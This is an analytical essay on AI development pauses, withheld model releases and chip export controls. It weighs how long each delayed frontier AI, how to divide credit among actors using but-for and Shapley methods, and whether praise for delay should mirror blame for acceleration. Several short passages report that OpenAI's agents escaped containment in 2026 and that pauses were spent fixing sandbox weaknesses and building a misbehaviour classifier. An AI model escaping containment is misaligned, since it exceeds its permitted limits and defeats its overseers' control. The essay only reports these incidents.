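### Announced pauses and actual delays

In the table below, the release delay is how much later the public got a model because of the decision. The frontier delay is given as a range. The low end depends on what rivals would have done, and the high end assumes the developer was in the lead and made up none of the lost time.

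| Case | What the developer or government announced | Observed release delay | Estimated frontier delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Staged release over nearly nine months | Nearly nine months, or six until others published a copy | None |
| First Claude, 2022 | Research use instead of public release | Ten to twelve months | None directly, perhaps some weeks through later investment |
| Open letter, 2023 | Request for a pause of at least six months | None | None |
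| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organisations only | About two months, until Fable 5 | None shown |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Suspension by government order, lifted after 18 days | 18 to 19 days without Fable 5, less for some Mythos 5 users | None shown, at most 18 days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | Vetted partners only, at the government's request | About two weeks | None shown |
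| OpenAI, July and August 2026 | Two-week RL pause, with the largest run on hold until 28 August | Unknown for Astra, probably no more than four weeks | Zero to six weeks |
| Anthropic, July and August 2026 | Higher-risk RL paused for several weeks, some of it still on hold on 31 August | None known | Zero to several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of frontier models paused for 11 days | None known | Zero to 11 days |
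| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | October release shelved | No new date announced with the decision | None shown |

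## Whether a delay helped, and who caused it

An actor deserves a share of the credit for a delay only if the delay did some good and the actor caused part of it. Two people who agree that export controls held a Chinese laboratory back by six months can still disagree about both points.

### Time for safety work and the cost of waiting

People who want to delay frontier AI argue that researchers need more time to make powerful AI safe and that governments need more time to build institutions to oversee it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues mainly against Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who consider superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) almost certain to end in disaster and want an indefinite global ban. Bostrom replies that waiting is dangerous too, because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure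 the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. He compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether and when to have a risky operation.

His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that AI kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

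(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. It's a comparison of averages, not advice to accept such a risk. The answer changes if people can also choose to wait.

For that choice, let p be the initial risk, m₀ the yearly death rate before a launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If safety work cuts the risk by a fraction g each year, then r = −ln(1 − g), and the wait in years that maximises life expectancy is

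t = (1/r) · ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year | Risk falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls slowly, but not so slowly that waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile. If the risk falls fast, a short wait is enough. Bostrom also tries versions in which people care less about the distant future, which usually lengthens the wait, and versions in which life after a launch is much better, which shortens it.

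The model probably exaggerates how many lives a short delay would lose. In it, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 0.75 percent of the world's population a year. If the risk from a launch is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, a six-month delay lowers it by one percentage point, which saves about 84 million lives in expectation. About 31 million people would die during the delay, and an immediate launch, with its 80 percent chance of success, would save 25 million of them in expectation. If safety work cut the risk by only 3 percent a year, the lives saved and lost would roughly balance.

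These sums count only people who are alive now. Someone who also cares about future generations will put far more weight on avoiding extinction, and Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays could then be justified. In the preface to a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that an overall verdict would have to consider other important factors. A critic there feared that people would quote the paper in support of acceleration anyway. In a discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that its stance is the correct one. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

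### Why the timing of a delay matters

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after a developer has built a system it could deploy, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. He assumes a burst of safety progress lasting weeks or months, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then a slowdown. So he favours a short pause once the system is built, and in many of his scenarios he would speed up development beforehand to reach that point sooner.

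If today's models are not yet the systems he has in mind, chip controls delayed Chinese developers by months at a less useful stage. Some of the withheld releases look closer to what he recommends, even though they didn't delay the capability itself. For example, Anthropic's staff could study Mythos Preview for weeks before any outsider had it.

An early pause can also make people less willing to pause later. Bostrom worries that they would see nothing come of the first one and conclude it was pointless. A pause that exempts national security could push AI work into the military, where outsiders have less oversight. But Bostrom thinks even a failed campaign for a pause might increase funding for safety research.

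Evidence could show how much a month of delay improves safety, though it can't settle how much future generations matter. During the pauses of 2026, OpenAI found and fixed weaknesses in its isolated environments, and Anthropic built a classifier to detect misbehaviour. Both are real gains, but neither company measured how much they lowered the risk of catastrophe or showed that it had to stop training to make them. Repeated safety tests on the same system during a pause would be more informative. Bostrom models such tests and finds that they help if developers launch sooner when a system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing.

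### Whether a longer lead makes the leader more careful

Slowing a follower doesn't postpone the first superintelligence unless the follower might have got there first. It can still help by giving the leader time to be careful, as Amodei hopes controls on China will. Bostrom thinks one of the more attractive kinds of pause is for a leader to use its own lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no new regulator, and it ends when a competitor catches up. In CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), McGuire says limits on China's computing power helped America gain a seven-month lead. He expects tighter limits on chips, models and chipmaking tools to extend it to years.

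A lead over China does little to help an American company slow down if its closest rival is also American. Chip controls therefore lead to more caution only when combined with regulation or a coordinated slowdown in the United States.

The American government may also prefer to keep the lead. CSIS describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach AGI will dominate for a century, and anyone who believes that has little reason to give up even a month of the lead. Abiri reports that in May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China. The moratorium didn't become law. Abiri is criticizing deregulation, not chip controls, but his example weakens the assumption that a government worried about China will use a lead to slow down.

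Controls could also make cooperation harder. Bostrom suggests that if America and China were equally advanced in AI, they might both suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. CSIS expects China to respond to the controls by pooling its chips in huge clusters and concealing some of them, perhaps in places that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. The United States might then learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. The hidden chips would make an agreement harder to verify, and American companies wouldn't know how much they could slow down without losing their lead. However, CSIS is forecasting what a Chinese planner might do, and China would have military reasons for secrecy even without the controls. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for an agreement.

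Michael Horowitz, another of the CFR contributors, thinks power will go to the country that puts AI to use fastest, and he doubts that the lead at the frontier matters most. In his view, a cheap and widely available model may be good enough for fast adoption. If he is right, a shortage that stops DeepSeek from serving most of its customers could matter more than a seven-month lag in capability.

If a lead encourages caution, American companies should test their models for longer when they are further ahead, and cut testing short when a strong Chinese model appears. If controls spoil cooperation, talks on AI safety should stall after new controls and recover when Washington relaxes them. The firm-level studies of export controls covered patents, revenue and staff, so they can't be used to test either prediction.

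### Dividing a nine-month delay

Suppose a delay did good and two developers caused it together. In the earlier race, developers A, B and C were due to finish in months 24, 30 and 33. A 12-month pause by A alone delays the frontier by six months, and the same pause by B alone doesn't delay it. If both pause, the frontier is delayed by nine months.

The but-for test credits each actor with whatever would not have happened without its action. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, defends this way of measuring the good a person does. When both developers pause, the delay is nine months. Without A's pause, the frontier would move back to month 24 and there would be no delay, so A gets credit for nine months. Without B's pause, the delay would still be six months, so B gets credit for three. Their credits add up to 12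 months, which is more than the actual delay.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this double counting. It adds the actors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average of what it adds:

| Order of joining | Added by A | Added by B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| B, then A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 7.5 | 1.5 | 9 |

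The order is used only for the calculation, so it doesn't matter who actually paused first. With two actors, the method credits each with the delay it would have achieved alone, plus half of the extra delay they produce together. Here the extra delay is three months, so A gets six months plus one and a half, and B gets one and a half. The but-for test instead credits both A and B with the full three extra months.

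Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members. They want the shares to add up to the total and not to depend on the members' names. If a member adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, they also want that member's share to be at least as large in the first situation. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. They note that the philosopher David Cooper would reject the condition that shares add up to the total. He compared some joint results to a stew whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients, so that no ingredient has a definite share of it. In the example, he might accept that six months are due to A but deny that anyone can divide the other three.

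Splitting those three months equally is also a choice. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, show that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to how American tort law divides harm, first by causation and then by responsibility. If A had twice B's weight, A would get eight months and B one.

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) reports a related criticism, that Shapley shares can put the most blame on whoever contributes most to a task. Likewise, A gets five times as much credit as B for an equally long pause, only because A was ahead. Whether equal sacrifices deserve equal praise is a separate question from who caused the delay.

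### Deciding what to do and sharing the credit

If developer A has already stopped, developer B should use the but-for figure to decide whether to pause too. B's pause would add three months of delay, which B should weigh against the downsides of pausing. If B used the Shapley figure of one and a half months instead, it would undervalue its pause.

Suppose a foundation wants to reward both developers and values each month of delay at $100 million. Paying by the but-for test would cost it $1.2 billion for a delay it values at $900 million. Paying by the Shapley value would cost exactly $900 million, with $750 million for A and $150 million for B. But if pausing costs B $200 million, B will refuse the Shapley payment, and the foundation will lose three months of delay that it values at $300 million. The but-for payment would be enough for B, but the foundation would then pay more in total than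 it thinks the delay is worth.

*Shapley values* (Sempere 2019) argues that people should also use the Shapley value to make decisions. In its example, Alice and Bob can jointly fund a project worth 15 units, or each fund a separate one worth 10. Under the but-for test, each gets credit for all 15 units of the joint project, so both may choose it even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. Under the Shapley value, each gets credit for only 7.5, so both prefer the separate projects. This works if they change their plans together. If only Alice switches, Bob's half of the joint project achieves nothing and the total falls from 15 to 10. The but-for test therefore gives the right answer for someone who can't influence what the others do, while the Shapley value can help people who are planning together.

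### When one cause would have been enough

But-for credit adds up to too much in the pause example, but it adds up to too little when either of two causes would have been enough. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, discuss a standard legal case where two careless people each start a fire, the fires merge and a house burns down. Each fire would have destroyed the house by itself, so neither person is responsible under the but-for test. Ferey and Dehez object that a cause can contribute to a result without being necessary for it. Under the Shapley value, each person would be responsible for half of the damage.

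Nvidia's undelivered H200s may be such a case. If the American rule, the Chinese rule and the supplier's own decision would each have been enough to keep the chips out of a laboratory, none of them gets credit for the delay under the but-for test, while each gets a third of it under the Shapley value. Sempere makes the same point about harm. If ten people publish copies of GPT-2 and the first copy does all the damage, none of them is to blame under the but-for test, while each gets a tenth of the blame under the Shapley value.

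Another legal test for these cases, known as NESS, counts an act as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. Each fire counts as a cause, because a set of conditions that includes it and no other fire is enough to burn the house down. But the test doesn't determine how much of the damage to attribute to each fire.

*Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) compares the three rules by the behaviour they encourage. Under the but-for test, two people may both be careless because each expects the other's carelessness to let them escape liability. NESS and the Shapley value remove this problem when the two act at the same time. Lando and Schweizer prefer the Shapley value, partly because it can account for an act that does both harm and good.

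The but-for test also needs a baseline. If a driver hits a pedestrian at 57 miles per hour where the limit is 50, an American court asks what would have happened at 50, not what would have happened if the driver had stayed at home. An analyst can compare the November 2026 rule with a world that never had chip controls or with the rules already in force. Only the second comparison measures what the new rule added. If the 2023 rule already covered rented chips, as BIS maintains, and BIS had been enforcing it that way, the new rule added less.

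### Chip controls and defences against distillation

Chinese laboratories lost access to rented chips and to distillation in the same period, so their delay is a joint result too. The table sets the earlier invented example, in which the two measures reinforce each other, beside one in which they overlap. The total delay is seven months in both:

| | Controls alone | Defences alone | Both | But-for credit (controls, defences) | Shapley credit (controls, defences) |
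|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They reinforce each other | 3 | 2 | 7 | 5 and 4 | 4 and 3 |
| They overlap | 5 | 4 | 7 | 3 and 2 | 4 and 3 |

Chip controls and limits on distillation reinforce each other when a laboratory that loses distillation needs more chips. In CFR's discussion, McGuire estimates that distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs. If so, chip controls probably had less effect while distillation was easy. But the two measures could also overlap, because a laboratory still waiting for chips to pretrain its flagship model loses little if it can't yet get the data for the next stage of training.

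The Shapley shares are the same in both cases, four months for the controls and three for the defences. They are a reasonable way to divide credit afterwards, but they don't measure what Washington would lose by lifting the controls. Only the but-for test measures that loss, which is five months in the first case and three in the second.

Credit also depends on how many actors one counts. Sempere found that dividing a government into ten agencies changed everyone's Shapley share. Suppose that in the first case the defences work only if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopt them, because a Chinese laboratory could otherwise distil whichever model was left undefended. If the companies are counted separately, each gets about 1.2 months of credit and the controls get 3.5 instead of four, though the delay is the same. But-for credit is even more sensitive to the number of actors. Each company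 can claim four months and the government five, which makes 17 months of credit for a seven-month delay.

To calculate any of these shares, an analyst needs to know when the model would have arrived with neither measure, with each one alone and with both. Only the last date is observable. Jessica Brandt, also writing for CFR, wants companies that distil American models to be sanctioned and added to the Entity List. Adding them to the list would make attribution even harder, because one listing would both restrict a laboratory's supply of chips and punish it for distillation.

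## Whether credit for delay should mirror blame for acceleration

The but-for test and the Shapley value can divide responsibility for an acceleration as easily as for a delay, since both start from arrival dates. But they don't settle whether slowing AI by three months deserves as much praise as speeding it up by three months deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, praise and blame may not correspond in that way, and blame has had far more attention.

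### The symmetry thesis

Let C(D) be the credit that an actor deserves for a delay of D months, where a negative delay is again an acceleration and negative credit means blame. The symmetry thesis is that

C(−D) = −C(D)

as long as three things are equal in the two cases: the strength of the evidence, the test for finding the counterfactual, and the amount of good or harm that the change of date does.

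A delay may prevent less harm than an acceleration of the same length causes. Suppose a system that arrives on schedule has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and safety research halves that risk every year. Arriving six months late would lower the risk to about 14 percent, and arriving six months early would raise it to about 28 percent. The acceleration adds about eight percentage points while the delay removes about six, so even someone who gives equal weight to harm caused and harm prevented would blame the acceleration about 40 percent more than they credited the delay. If research cut the risk by only 10 percent a year, each change would shift the risk by about one point, and the blame and credit would be nearly equal.

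The condition on evidence rules out a common double standard. Christiano and his critic were both guessing when they put the effect of releasing ChatGPT at anywhere from one to sixteen weeks. Anyone who demands measurements before crediting Anthropic for keeping its first Claude private in 2022 should also demand them before blaming OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT.

### "Someone else would have built it"

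The best argument for the thesis is consistency. In the invented race between three developers, A reaches the capability in month 24 and B in month 30. If critics blame A for building it, A can answer that it is responsible for only six months of acceleration, because the world would have had the capability by month 30 anyway. If A abandons the project instead, the capability arrives in month 30, so A can claim credit for only six months of delay. The figures match because both compare the world in which A builds the system with the world in which it doesn't.

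If a company's closest rival is a month behind, building a capability brings it forward by a month, and pausing delays it by a month at most. The company therefore can't cite that rival to excuse building and then ignore it when claiming credit for a pause. Critics who say a pause achieved nothing because "someone else will build it anyway" likewise can't blame the same company, at the same moment, for bringing the capability forward by a year.

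OpenAI may have been much further ahead in late 2022 than it was in September 2026, in which case heavy blame for ChatGPT and slight credit for the later pause could both be right. Copying also matters, because the more rivals copy a lab's work, the weaker its excuse that they would have built the capability anyway, and the more credit it deserves for withdrawing. If B is six months behind A and would need three more months without A's work to learn from, A brings the capability forward by nine months if it builds it and delays it by nine months if it withdraws.

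Consistency also requires a developer to use the same causal test for its blame and its credit, whichever test it prefers. Suppose two developers would finish in the same month. The but-for test gives neither of them any blame for building or any credit for stopping alone. The Shapley value gives each half the blame if both build and half the credit if both stop. A developer that used the but-for test for blame and the Shapley value for credit could take half the credit for stopping but would accept no blame for building.

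The points above concern causes. Someone can agree that delay and acceleration should be measured the same way and still think that praise requires more than a good effect.

### When stopping is a duty

If a laboratory's training endangers the public, continuing it is wrong, and people have a right to expect the laboratory to stop, as they would a speeding driver. On this view, the laboratory deserves blame for the weeks it continued and no praise for stopping. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 seems to fit this description, since the company had just found that it couldn't contain its own agents.

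A duty to pause only changes the point from which people measure credit and blame. Suppose a laboratory needs two weeks to repair a faulty containment system, and nobody could reasonably ask for more. If it stops for two weeks, it earns neither praise nor blame. If it stops for six, it exceeds its duty by four weeks, and if it doesn't stop, it falls two weeks short. A week above the duty can still count as much as a week below it. People who disagree about praising a pause may therefore agree about symmetry and disagree about how long the laboratory had a duty to pause.

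Climate ethics offers a standard for judging how cautious OpenAI should have been. In *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, the philosophers Barry and Cullity argue that recklessness depends on the probabilities supported by the evidence that someone should have been aware of when acting. Someone who fires a gun in a crowded street is reckless even if an expert could have calculated that the bullet would miss everyone. By this standard, a laboratory can be obliged to pause even if the pause later turns out to have been unnecessary. OpenAI had a clear warning after the July attack, so it was obliged to be more cautious than a laboratory whose agents had never escaped.

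The argument from duty does leave one asymmetry. A pause that exactly meets a duty may delay AI by weeks and earn no credit, whereas failing to pause earns blame. Even this is disputable, because people often praise someone who does a duty at great personal sacrifice. The argument is also much weaker against chip controls. A government that denies chips to a foreign laboratory, unlike the driver who slows down, is restraining a risk that somebody else creates.

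### Effects that nobody aimed at

The officials who wrote the chip rules never said they aimed to gain time for safety research. If people deserve praise only for good effects they aimed at, these officials deserve none for a safer timetable, even if their rules produced one. But applied to blame, the same standard would seem to excuse OpenAI for any race it started by releasing ChatGPT, since that presumably wasn't its aim.

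Most people don't judge good and bad side effects the same way. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme purely for profit. Some read that the programme would also harm the environment, and others that it would help the environment. In both versions the chairman says he doesn't care about the environment at all. Of those who read about the harm, 82 percent said he caused it intentionally, but only 23 percent of those who read about the help said he helped intentionally.

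In a second experiment, 42 people judged a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When his order sent soldiers into the line of fire, 77 percent said he had put them there intentionally. When the same order took soldiers out of the line of fire, 30 percent said he had moved them out intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated blame for the harm at an average of 4.8 out of six and praise for the help at 1.4.

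The result also holds outside Manhattan. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) tested the chairman's story on 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. Of those who read the harmful version, 90.5 percent thought he had acted intentionally, compared with 7.5 percent of those who read the helpful one. On a scale from one to six, blame averaged 5.2 and praise 2.4. Among people who thought he had acted intentionally, blame still exceeded praise by 1.4 points, about half the overall gap, though only 86 of them had read the helpful version.

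The gap is much smaller when the person means to do good. Guglielmo and Malle (2019), in *Asymmetric morality*, compared good and bad acts that were about equally extreme, or adjusted the results for any difference. One pair was deciding to donate to a children's charity and deciding to steal from it. Their four studies gave mixed results:

| Study | Participants | Average blame | Average praise | Scale | Clear difference? |
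|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 students | 3.7 | 2.9 | Up to 5 | Yes |
| 2 | 92 adults at a transit centre | 4.2 | 4.0 | 0 to 7 | No |
| 3 | 55 adults at a transit centre | 2.3 | 1.8 | Up to 5 | Yes |
| 4, mixed questions | 168 people online | 6.0 | 5.8 | 1 to 7 | No |
| 4, one question throughout | 254 people online | 5.8 | 5.1 | 1 to 7 | Yes |

When Guglielmo and Malle combined the samples, blame exceeded praise by about a third of a standard deviation, with a 95 percent range from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds.

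The difference between these results and Knobe's suggests why his chairman gets so little praise. The chairman's indifference to the environment is a fault whether the programme harms it or helps it. His opposite would be a man who cares about the good he does, and Guglielmo and Malle's donor is closer to that. Once aim is also held equal, most of the asymmetry in Knobe's story no longer counts against the symmetry thesis.

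On this reading, officials who slowed AI while seeking an American lead deserve little admiration for making it safer, and a company that knowingly added to the danger for profit can deserve blame even if it didn't want a race. Neither judgement changes how many months AI was delayed or sped up. Congress would need to know what a chip rule achieved before deciding whether to keep it, whatever officials intended. Supporters of the same rule can also deserve different amounts of praise, since some, like Amodei, wanted the lead partly so that democracies could be careful without falling behind.

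### Whether praise needs less freedom than blame

Companies often say that competition leaves them no choice but to hurry. In *Asymmetrical freedom*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (1980) argues that people who do the right thing for the right reasons are responsible for it even if they could not have acted differently, while people who do wrong are responsible only if they could have. Her argument gives a reason to take the companies' excuse seriously and still praise those that stop. A laboratory director who sees that a system is dangerous and finds it unthinkable to go on deserves praise for stopping, although in a sense she had no alternative. A director who carries on deserves blame only if he was able to stop.

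Dana Nelkin develops this asymmetry in her 2011 book *Making Sense of Freedom and Responsibility*. She argues that people are responsible for what they do if they can recognise good reasons and act on them. A director who stops for good reasons is exercising that ability, so she is responsible even if she couldn't have carried on. A director who carries on despite those reasons is responsible only if he could have recognised them and stopped. This argument, unlike those from duty and aim, makes it easier to praise restraint than to blame acceleration.

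Other philosophers treat praise and blame more equally. Incompatibilists think that nobody is responsible for an act that prior causes made inevitable. A review of Nelkin's book in *Philosophy in Review* (2013) reports that they find her account incomplete because it doesn't always require that a person could have acted otherwise. They would require this for praise as well as blame. Fischer instead weakens the requirement, arguing in *Responsibility and Failure* that people can be responsible for something they couldn't avoid if their inability to avoid it had nothing to do with why they did it.

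Suppose OpenAI paused training, and officials had secretly prepared an order to halt it if the company did not. OpenAI could not have continued, but the order played no part in its decision, so by Fischer's reasoning OpenAI is still responsible for the pause. Suppose also that a board would have replaced any chief executive who refused to speed up, but the chief executive never considered refusing. By the same reasoning, he is responsible for the acceleration.

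The asymmetry seldom excuses a company that hurried. Competition makes pausing expensive, but the pauses of 2026 show that large laboratories can do it and survive. Wolf's condition that praise requires acting well for good reasons also rules out credit for much apparent restraint. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it was obeying a government order that it disputed, so it can't claim praise on those terms for the 18-day withdrawal.

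### Rewards for restraint

Even if a company only did its duty, praising it might encourage others to do the same. A company that pauses loses revenue and may lose its lead, but a good reputation with customers, employees and regulators could make up for part of that loss. By this argument, the right amount of praise is whatever produces the most useful restraint, which could be more or less than the company deserves.

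The difficulty is that a company can promise not to train a model it never planned to train. *Which Matters More*, a psychological study of blame and praise, points out that a mistaken accusation can damage relationships or provoke retaliation, while false praise seems to harm neither the giver nor the recipient. But false praise for one laboratory does harm its competitors. If a company that merely announced a pause gets the same reputation as one that gave up weeks of training, the second company has less reason to stop next time.

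A little algebra shows what it would take to make honesty pay. Let c be the cost of a real pause, R the value of the praise, q the chance that outsiders expose a sham, and P the loss to a company whose sham they expose. A real pause pays better than a sham one when

q(R + P) > c

If a real pause costs $200 million and the praise for it is worth $250 million, outsiders would have to expose more than 80 percent of fake pauses to make a real one the better choice when faking carries no penalty. If they expose only 40 percent, the penalty for being caught has to exceed $250 million. Generous praise for restraint therefore works best alongside inspection and severe blame for pretending.

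People seem to discount good intentions. In Guglielmo and Malle's third study, average praise was 1.3 points for thinking about a good act, 1.2 for wanting to do it and 1.6 for planning it. For a bad act, blame rose more steeply across the same stages, from 1.2 to 1.9 to 2.5. The researchers suggest that praising intentions too generously might make people less likely to act on them. That is a reason to wait until a pause is over, and preferably verified, before praising it.

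Waiting won't help if the public doesn't value prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in about 3,000 American counties at the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study was observational, but it controlled for permanent differences between counties and for national swings. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood protection, brought no detectable gain.

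Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, yet the government spent some $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. One possible reason is that voters can't see how bad a flood would have been without the protection. The data better support another explanation. Voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris.

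A delay to AI would be hard to reward because nobody can point to an accident it prevented and the benefit would be spread over everyone. However, the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 paper, concludes that voters want disaster preparedness more than legislators assume. If so, politicians who explained what they had prevented might get more credit than Healy and Malhotra's results suggest.

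### How people judge and how they should

By Healy and Malhotra's estimates, voters who reward disaster relief but not prevention encourage governments to let avoidable damage happen. That damage is a reason to think voters should give credit for prevention, even though the findings show that they don't.

The same caution applies to the studies of blame. Knobe says that ordinary language is not "a court of final appeal" about which acts are intentional. Philosophers still disagree about whether people who condemn the chairman in his study are mistaken, and nearly everyone in a large sample can share an error. Blaming accelerators more than we praise those who slow AI down requires a reason that would still convince someone who knew about the bias. The chairman's indifference is such a reason, because it explains why he deserves little praise for helping and doesn't depend on how many people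 agree.

Guglielmo and Malle explain the asymmetry by what blame and praise do for a community. Blame discourages harmful acts before they happen, while praise reinforces good ones afterwards. If they are right, a community may do well to blame more strongly than it praises. Like the argument for rewarding restraint, this justification rests on results, and it leaves open whether a developer who sped AI up by a month deserves more blame than another deserves praise for delaying it by a month. None of these studies covered AI. They are more useful for predicting opinion than for deciding who deserves credit, and they suggest that a government whose chip rule made AI safer by accident would get little praise for it.

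### Paying back an earlier acceleration

If delay and acceleration were exact opposites, a laboratory that had sped AI up by three months could cancel the blame by slowing it down by three. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) rejects a similar claim that people make about carbon emissions. The claim, which the paper calls moral equivalence, is that someone who emits and offsets is in the same moral position as someone who never emitted. If it were true, an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt by spending about $210 on offsets.

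Barry and Cullity defend a narrower claim, which they illustrate with an example about a river. Motorboats upstream release a toxin that endangers people downstream. Meg drives a motorboat but also runs a machine that removes as much toxin as she adds. Nobody downstream is more likely to be harmed than if she had stayed at home, so Barry and Cullity think she imposes no risk. Greg also drives a motorboat there, but he runs his machine in a different river. He makes one group of people safer and another less safe, and the benefit to the first doesn't obviously justify the risk to the second.

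Barry and Cullity distinguish two kinds of carbon offset. They argue that removing greenhouse gas from the atmosphere ("sequestering") can cancel the risk a person has added, but that paying other people not to emit ("forestalling") cannot. Berkey (2024), in *When Is It Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?*, doubts that the distinction is as important as they think. Barry and Cullity don't claim that cancelling a risk makes the whole course of action blameless.

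A laboratory that lobbies for controls on its rivals' chips is engaged in a kind of forestalling, because it gets others to add less risk while it continues to add its own. A laboratory that pauses merely adds less risk than it had planned. Safety work that reduces the danger from systems the laboratory helped bring forward would be the closest match to Meg's machine. If the danger is a worldwide catastrophe, everyone is exposed to it, so the people put at risk by the acceleration also benefit from the later delay. If the danger is job losses or local attacks, the people who suffer from the acceleration may not be those who gain from the delay, which would put the laboratory in Greg's position.

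The timing of offsets also matters. The philosopher John Broome estimated that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total, assuming the gas stays in the atmosphere for more than 1,000 years. Barry and Cullity calculate that if offsets take effect a year late, only about a thousandth of that harm remains, or four hours of life.

In AI, a later delay is less able to make up for an earlier acceleration, because a dangerous system could arrive in between. Suppose a release brings every later milestone forward by four months, and two years afterwards a pause moves all remaining milestones back by four months. If there is a 5 percent chance that the first truly dangerous system arrives during those two years, the expected loss of preparation time is about six days, but if the chance is 50 percent, it is two months. Developers who think such systems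 are close therefore have the weakest case for speeding up now and slowing down later to compensate.

A laboratory may also be unable to undo the acceleration it caused. If a release drew investors into the field and sped up every developer by three months, the laboratory's own pause won't make those investors leave. If the laboratory is one month ahead and its pause doesn't slow its rivals, even a year's pause would recover only one of the three months. And a pause that the laboratory was already obliged to take for safety reasons can't make up for earlier acceleration, just as a driver can't make up for speeding on Monday by keeping to the limit on Tuesday.

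### A chip control, a pause and a withheld model

The table shows how each position would treat three kinds of case.

| Position | Chip control | Unilateral pause | Withheld model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Credit for the follower's delay, blame for any American speed-up | Credit for the delay, which the company's lead limits | Credit for later public access and any investment it postponed |
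| Duty | Little change, since the government restrains others | Credit only for time beyond what safety required | None if release would have been reckless |
| Aim | Little praise for safety if officials wanted an American lead | Praise if the company stopped because of the danger | Praise if the company feared misuse, less if it lacked chips |
| Freedom | Little change, since officials had a choice | Praise for good reasons, even without an alternative | The same as for a pause |
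| Incentive | Reward measured effects, whatever the motive | Reward once outsiders have verified it | Reward if withholding was costly |

Selling China three million H200s would have moved Chinese developers ahead by roughly three to five months, according to the shortfall formula. Anyone who would blame the US government for that acceleration should credit it with the same three to five months of delay if it refuses to sell. They would also have to count any time American companies gained by buying the chips instead.

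If a company skipped 11 days of safety checks to release a model sooner, critics would be angry mostly about the risk and hardly at all about getting the model 11 days early. To be consistent, they must judge the opposite case, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September 2026, by the weaknesses OpenAI repaired as well as by the time it lost. A short pause can deserve credit for such repairs even if it never delayed frontier AI, though OpenAI may have been obliged to make them anyway.

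Anthropic's decision to keep the first Claude private was almost the exact opposite of OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT a few months later. If ChatGPT sped up AI by starting a boom, and Claude would have had the same effect, then Anthropic deserves credit for not starting one sooner. That credit covers only the delay until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI can't cite the unreleased Claude as proof that someone else would have started the boom, because Anthropic was holding it back. Christiano thought that GPT-4 would soon have drawn the same attention. If he was right, the timing of ChatGPT's release mattered less, but GPT-4 was also OpenAI's model, so it doesn't show that someone else would have started the boom.
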